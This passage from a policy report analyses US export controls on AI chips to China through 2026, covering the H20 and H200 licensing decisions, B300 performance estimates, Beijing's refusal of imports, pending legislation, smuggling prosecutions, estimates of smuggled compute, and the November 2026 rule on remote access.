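In July the State Department also closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. A spokesperson said the reorganisation had sped up decisions without harming core capabilities. But at BIS, tens of thousands of licence applications piled up, which held up American exporters and also kept chips and tools from Chinese buyers. For a time, the staff shortage made the controls stricter than anyone had decided to make them. BIS would get 59 percent more funding if Congress agreed.

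Three people told the magazine that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had limited access to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Officials drafted the design-software controls without involving BIS staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the company's case directly to President Trump. On 11 August Trump called the H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete", and two analysts recognised the wording from Nvidia's private talking points.

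Decisions on AI policy increasingly fell to a few people, above all Lutnick and Sacks, who appeared to disagree about how many chips China could make. Lutnick told lawmakers in June that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. In August Sacks criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

### The argument over sales

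If Lutnick's figure was right, American chips would fill a shortage that China could not fill itself. Liza Tobin, who was China director at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, made this her main objection to the H20 deal. She said China wanted to be self-reliant in advanced AI chips but had not managed it, so the United States had given it "a bridge" from its present constraints to its long-term goal. Jake Sullivan told the magazine that the most advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages, and that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation".

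Nvidia answered that the Biden controls had cost the American public billions in tax revenue and "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". It compared commercial chips to jetliners and pickup trucks, which the government does not control. Sacks had made a similar case about markets outside China. The claim about Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can supply. A company that already sells everything it makes cannot take over a rival's customers, though it can charge more and spend the profit on expansion. The damage Nvidia described would therefore come mostly in later years. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls pushed China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency and that the US government should not expand its intervention.

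Dean Ball, who had called the military rationale "a nice lie", thought the Chinese army would do what it wanted with AI whether or not China could buy the H20. If the controls are really economic, as Ball believed, trading them for rare earths violates no principle, and it matters only whether the United States got enough in return. Sullivan thought it was a mistake to trade them at all.

Chris McGuire, who had helped design the Biden controls, estimated Chinese output in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from the autumn of 2025. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei was 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implied about 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia expected to make 5 million, and McGuire rated each one at five to six times a Huawei chip. On the figures more favourable to Huawei, Nvidia's lead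 in new computing power was therefore:

5,000,000 × 5 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 83 times

Using the Commerce Department's number and a factor of six, Nvidia's lead over Huawei is 150-fold. McGuire thought each Nvidia chip might be worth ten of Huawei's in 2026. If Nvidia again made 5 million chips and Huawei doubled its output, Nvidia's lead would still be about 83-fold.

These calculations exaggerate the gap. They treat every Nvidia chip as one of its best and count all of Nvidia's output as American, though the company sells worldwide. McGuire put the American share of global compute at well over half, so counting half of Nvidia's output as American still leaves a lead of about 40 times in new chips. The calculations also leave out the Nvidia chips China bought in earlier years. McGuire helped write the controls, so he had reason to think well of them. But the Commerce Department's lower figure came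 from an administration that was loosening limits on chip sales, and a higher figure would have suited that policy better.

McGuire also pointed out that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, which TSMC could still manufacture. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress in November 2025, McGuire (2025) calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best chip would have 4 percent of the power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027, down from 20 percent.

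McGuire thought the new policy distorted the debate by giving American companies an incentive to exaggerate what Huawei could do, since Washington was now willing to sell chips slightly better than China's best. Huang had just said China was "nanoseconds behind".

### Half a B300

At the August press conference, Trump also said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of the B300, its next-generation chip, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told the magazine that even half a B300 would outperform the H100 and far exceed the 2023 limits.

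A rough calculation supports Heim. The H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368. Tom's Hardware puts the H200, a later chip of the H100's generation, at roughly six times the H20 and close to the H100, so both score about 14,200. McGuire said in autumn 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. If the B300 is that chip, it scores about 56,800, compared with the 2023 limit of 4,800.

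| Chip | Approximate score | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| H100 and H200 | 14,200 | 3.0 |
| B300 with half its power removed | 28,400 | 5.9 |
| B300 with 30 percent removed | 39,800 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 56,800 | 11.8 |

The inputs are rounded, but only a large error in them would change the result. Nvidia would have to cut a B300's processing power by more than 90 percent to bring it under 4,800.

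Saif Khan, another designer of the Biden controls, said that selling unlimited numbers of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could buy more of them. Two half-power chips do as much arithmetic as one whole chip, though the buyer pays for extra electricity, space and cabling, and loses some time while the chips exchange data. McGuire said that when he worked on this question in government, analysts assumed China could link its chips without any loss. On that assumption Khan is right, because the cut would make computing power more expensive for Chinese companies without limiting how much they could have. But his claim depends on sales being unlimited. If the government also capped the number of chips, it would still restrict China's total computing power, and the cap would matter more than how much each chip's power was cut.

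### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

According to Lewis (2026), in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, Trump decided in December 2025 against selling a chip from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and approved the older H200 in exchange for a 25 percent charge. Under the rule BIS issued on 13 January 2026, officials would review each application individually, although the H200's score was about three times the level that had meant near-certain refusal in 2023. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and each chip had to pass through the United States on its way to China so that the government could collect the 25 percent as an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the H200 decision and a simultaneous push in Congress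 to restrict cloud access sent "mixed signals" about US aims.

Washington approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips. If all ten had the same allowance, they could buy up to a million H200s, compared with the 600,000 weaker chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. The licences alone could have more than doubled China's supply of new computing power that year.

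Very few of the chips reached China. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler spoke of a "very small quantity", Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

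The main obstacle was now the Chinese government, which was reluctant to make the country more dependent on American technology. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in the summer that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favor Chinese chips for running the models.

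On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The $2.4 billion sales figure fits the reported deliveries better than the reported stockpile. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 chips, or somewhat more, since the price included the rest of the server. That is about the total for several companies receiving 10,000 chips each, but only about a tenth of the number said to be waiting in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the two sources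 overestimated how many were there.

Beijing's behaviour does not fully fit either side's argument in the Washington debate. Tobin had expected China to use American chips as a bridge, but Beijing turned most of them away. Nvidia had argued that a ban helped Huawei, and Beijing evidently agreed that American competition would hurt Chinese chipmakers, since it kept most of that competition out. But it still let in chips for training, the use Tobin had worried about and the one for which Chinese products were weakest.

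Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, the eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Computing power was evidently still scarce in China, despite Huawei's production that year.

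### ASML's machines and the MATCH Act

How long the shortage lasts depends largely on chipmaking equipment. McGuire judged in his testimony that a Chinese factory using only Chinese machines could probably make chips no better than 90 nanometres, a generation that first came to market in 2004. ASML's chief executive had said in late 2024 that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines, its EUV scanners. ASML has an obvious interest in that forecast, but McGuire also doubted that China could make chips at 5 nanometres or below without EUV, or at least more than a few that worked.

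China can expand its 7-nanometre production with the older DUV machines, and it was buying them in large numbers. The American rule of October 2023 had blocked some Dutch sales of immersion scanners, yet McGuire counted 90 sold to China in 2024, about 70 percent of ASML's worldwide total and up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The Netherlands and Japan still allowed some of these sales. They also let their companies supply less advanced tools to China's leading factories and service the machines there, which American companies could not do.

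This helps to explain why SMIC kept its 7-nanometre factory running after American suppliers left, which had troubled Allen in 2023. McGuire thought that China probably could not keep its DUV machines working without ASML's technicians. He also cited a congressional investigation of Chinese buyers that American toolmakers could no longer supply. ASML and Tokyo Electron's revenue from those buyers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. McGuire recommended ending the exemption from American rules that the two allied governments had received in 2024, and restoring it to any country that fully matched the American controls.

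The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would restrict sales and servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

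In July lawmakers added the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A president could not offer Blackwell chips in trade talks while such a ban was in force. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. This time, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*, White House officials gave congressional staff comments on the proposals in late October.

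Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the following year. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it. China still accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch government insisted that it alone should decide what Dutch companies may export.

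## Smuggling and rented chips, 2024 to December 2026

Smugglers were delivering some banned Nvidia chips to China while officials in Washington argued over which ones the company could sell there. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", meaning the transfer of controlled chips to buyers or countries barred from having them. That March Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, had published a report on chip smuggling. He told The Wire China that within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting, and that it then insisted there was no evidence. Hammond thought only someone "totally uninformed" could believe that. By the end of the year, a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case that began in 2024.

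### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department said it had broken up a smuggling ring. The ring had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, many of them H200s. Eliot Chen reconstructed the case, known as Operation Gatekeeper, for The Wire China in *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (March 2026). He found that the ring had sought about 7,000 chips over eight months from October 2024.

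The Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, used a Houston shell company called Hao Global to buy the chips from Lenovo, the computer maker, which also supplies data centres with Nvidia chips. Two Chinese companies provided the money through intermediaries in several Asian countries. Hsu's first order, for 60 circuit boards holding up to eight H100s each, cost $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the customer was American, and the boards travelled through Asia to a buyer in Shenzhen with little difficulty.

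The second order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million. Court documents identified the buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company owned, on paper, by one individual. Chen traced it to Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen company that handles logistics for data centres. Someone had used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Barboza had used similar records in 2020 to map a Chinese state-owned group. After Chen contacted Shengda, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline. The records make it unlikely that Fortune Global acted independently, but Shengda is itself a logistics company, so the chips may have been meant for one of its customers.

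In February 2025 BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta. The ring then used warehouses around New York, where investigators say workers disguised the chips before sending them abroad. In May the agents received a tip about a warehouse in New Jersey, sent in an undercover colleague and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. A person connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, and the ring sent a team to inspect them before paying the money into a government-controlled account. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks to collect the chips, the agents detained the shipment.

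Hsu pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York computer services business, of running the operation to disguise the chips. They accuse Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, of organising the inspection. As of March 2026, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston.

Chen found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The company called the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified paperwork and assurances. That description fits the first order better than the second, because Hsu had told Lenovo that the second batch was for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo therefore knew those chips would leave the United States, but not their real destination.

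Nvidia said it sold mainly to well-known partners who worked with it to follow the export rules. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thought that even if Nvidia checked its own customers perfectly, it could not prevent smuggling if a server maker failed to check the next buyer. He asked whether Lenovo should have done more. He also believed that many traders smuggle opportunistically, because reselling chips pays better than their usual business. Epoch AI, a research group, puts resale prices as high as 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the margin on Hsu's second order would have been roughly $28 million to $56 million before the smugglers' costs.

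Lennart Heim, by then an independent analyst, was struck that the ring operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. He wondered how many others there were. He wanted sellers to check their customers more carefully, but thought it would cost too much to stop all smuggling.

Grunewald recommended paying informants and suggested that they could receive a share of the penalty. The New Jersey seizure depended on a tip, and a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 would give people more reason to report violations. The sums could be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chipmaking machines through South Korea to a listed Chinese company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), and one percent of that would be $2.5 million. A shell company has much less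 to lose, so a share of the penalty would probably do more to attract informants inside established firms. Tips would be especially useful to the bureau now that it has lost so many staff.

### How many chips reach China

Heim thought schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that developers need for the most advanced models. But a few thousand chips could be useful to research institutes, or to military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia replied that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". That claim is hard to reconcile with estimates that Huawei made only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025, unless Nvidia was also counting much simpler processors.

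Heim was right about this ring. All 7,000 chips would have been only 7 percent of the smallest cluster he had in mind, and the plea agreement indicates that about 1,800 reached China. The smuggling trade as a whole is much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is based on computing power, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time.

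Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, or that have gone missing. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two cases: 141,000 in an indictment involving the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

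A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the roughly 30,000 others reached China. Apply a discount of 20 percent for unreliable reports, and assume that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

(105,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's median for this part, from a more detailed simulation, is about 530,000. The simplified total rises to 1.5 million if only a tenth of smuggling is detected, and falls to 190,000 if four-fifths is. Nobody knows the true detection rate. The researchers based their central figure of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

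The second estimate is based on the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers by how much each sells and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gives a median of about 700,000. The two results are close but not fully independent, because both draw on some of the same news reports. The market model also follows an earlier CNAS study that Grunewald co-wrote, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

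In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse people connected with the company of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. That is almost 16 times the value of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. If the allegations are true, one smuggling network handled enough computing power for a cluster of the size Heim described.

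Smugglers probably did not deliver all of it to one developer. The indictment describes a network of brokers, and Chinese dealers told reporters in 2024 about orders of a few hundred chips and one of 2,000. Chips scattered among many buyers add to China's total computing power but cannot easily train one very large model. Some developers may have obtained more. Reuters reported in early 2026, citing an unnamed senior official, that DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States still bans from China. Heim's conclusion therefore holds for a ring like Hsu's, but not necessarily for a larger network or a developer that buys from several networks.

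Chen suggested that legal H200 sales might reduce smuggling. By November the Commerce Department had approved sales of about 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to congressional records cited in the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Those chips have more total computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. But Beijing refused most of them, and companies that wanted Blackwell chips still could not import them legally.

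### Renting chips abroad

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. A Chinese developer can send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result. The 2023 rules limited the chips Chinese companies could buy abroad but let them rent time on someone else's chips. In April 2026 renting was still generally legal if the parties observed sanctions and restrictions on how customers could use the chips.

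Stopping smuggling would therefore not have stopped Chinese companies from using the chips. An inspector who finds every chip in place can rule out smuggling from that site, but still doesn't know who is using the chips. To find out, the government needs the data centre's customer records and information about who owns those customers. Renting leaves Washington more control than smuggling, because a data centre can cut off a customer, whereas a smuggled chip is very hard to recover.

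### The allegations about Megaspeed

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap raises suspicion of smuggling but does not prove it, since the missing chips could be in storage or at sites the count did not include. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

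Megaspeed rejected the report as misleading and said it might sue, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out inspections over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia also said investigators had "debunked" the claims in 2025. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department began investigating in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department. But at the end of November 2026, the Associated Press reported that both departments were still conducting a criminal investigation.

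Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases and whether servers shipped to Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. The authorities questioned Megaspeed's then chief executive but concluded that they had too little evidence of a crime, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Megaspeed said in November 2026 that its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate internally. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips had never entered the country and that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them.

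Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" and whether it had pushed questionable sales to raise its revenue. He wanted the board to appoint a chief executive from outside the company, but it unanimously reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned. The board said that information from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*).

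On 30 November Nvidia announced that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised three new compliance and security officers and said it would continue to inspect customers' sites. These measures could help settle a case like Megaspeed's by showing where missing chips are, but they would not show who rents the chips that stay in place.

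### The rule of 16 November 2026

The government had already moved to restrict chip rentals through a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as an executive order requires. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that BIS had always written its own rules before.

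The first part covers remote access. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application individually. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator also needs a licence.

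Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, times 8), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 200 of the newer B300s. That is less than one percent of the smallest cluster Heim associated with the most advanced models, and low enough to cover some of the research and military uses he worried about. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but the threshold does not appear to combine what a customer rents from unconnected ones. This matters more for running finished models than for training large ones, which requires fast links between chips.

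The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS argues these systems do not pose the same security threat. But chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so the exemption works only if data centre operators know what their customers are doing.

The second part, on smuggling, now requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence if the parties meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. These measures are much narrower than the diffusion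 rule, which the new rule formally rescinds.

The United Arab Emirates, one of the countries that had worried Biden's officials, is not among the five. In July BIS had approved licence-free shipments of AI chips to the Emirati government and certain companies, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The choice of countries seems to reflect diplomatic ties as well as smuggling risk. The remote-access rule still applies to data centres in the Emirates.

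A third part concerns chip factories. After reports in October 2024 that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, BIS required factories to check their customers more closely. Under the current rules, a factory must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip. The new rule gives designers fewer ways to show that their chips are not controlled if they or their parent companies are in restricted countries.

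In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, welcomed the rule as an important step toward closing loopholes that China had used for years. Morrison Foerster called some of what BIS says about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". This matters to operators that rented chips to Chinese companies in the belief that it was legal. Those that already supply more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January.
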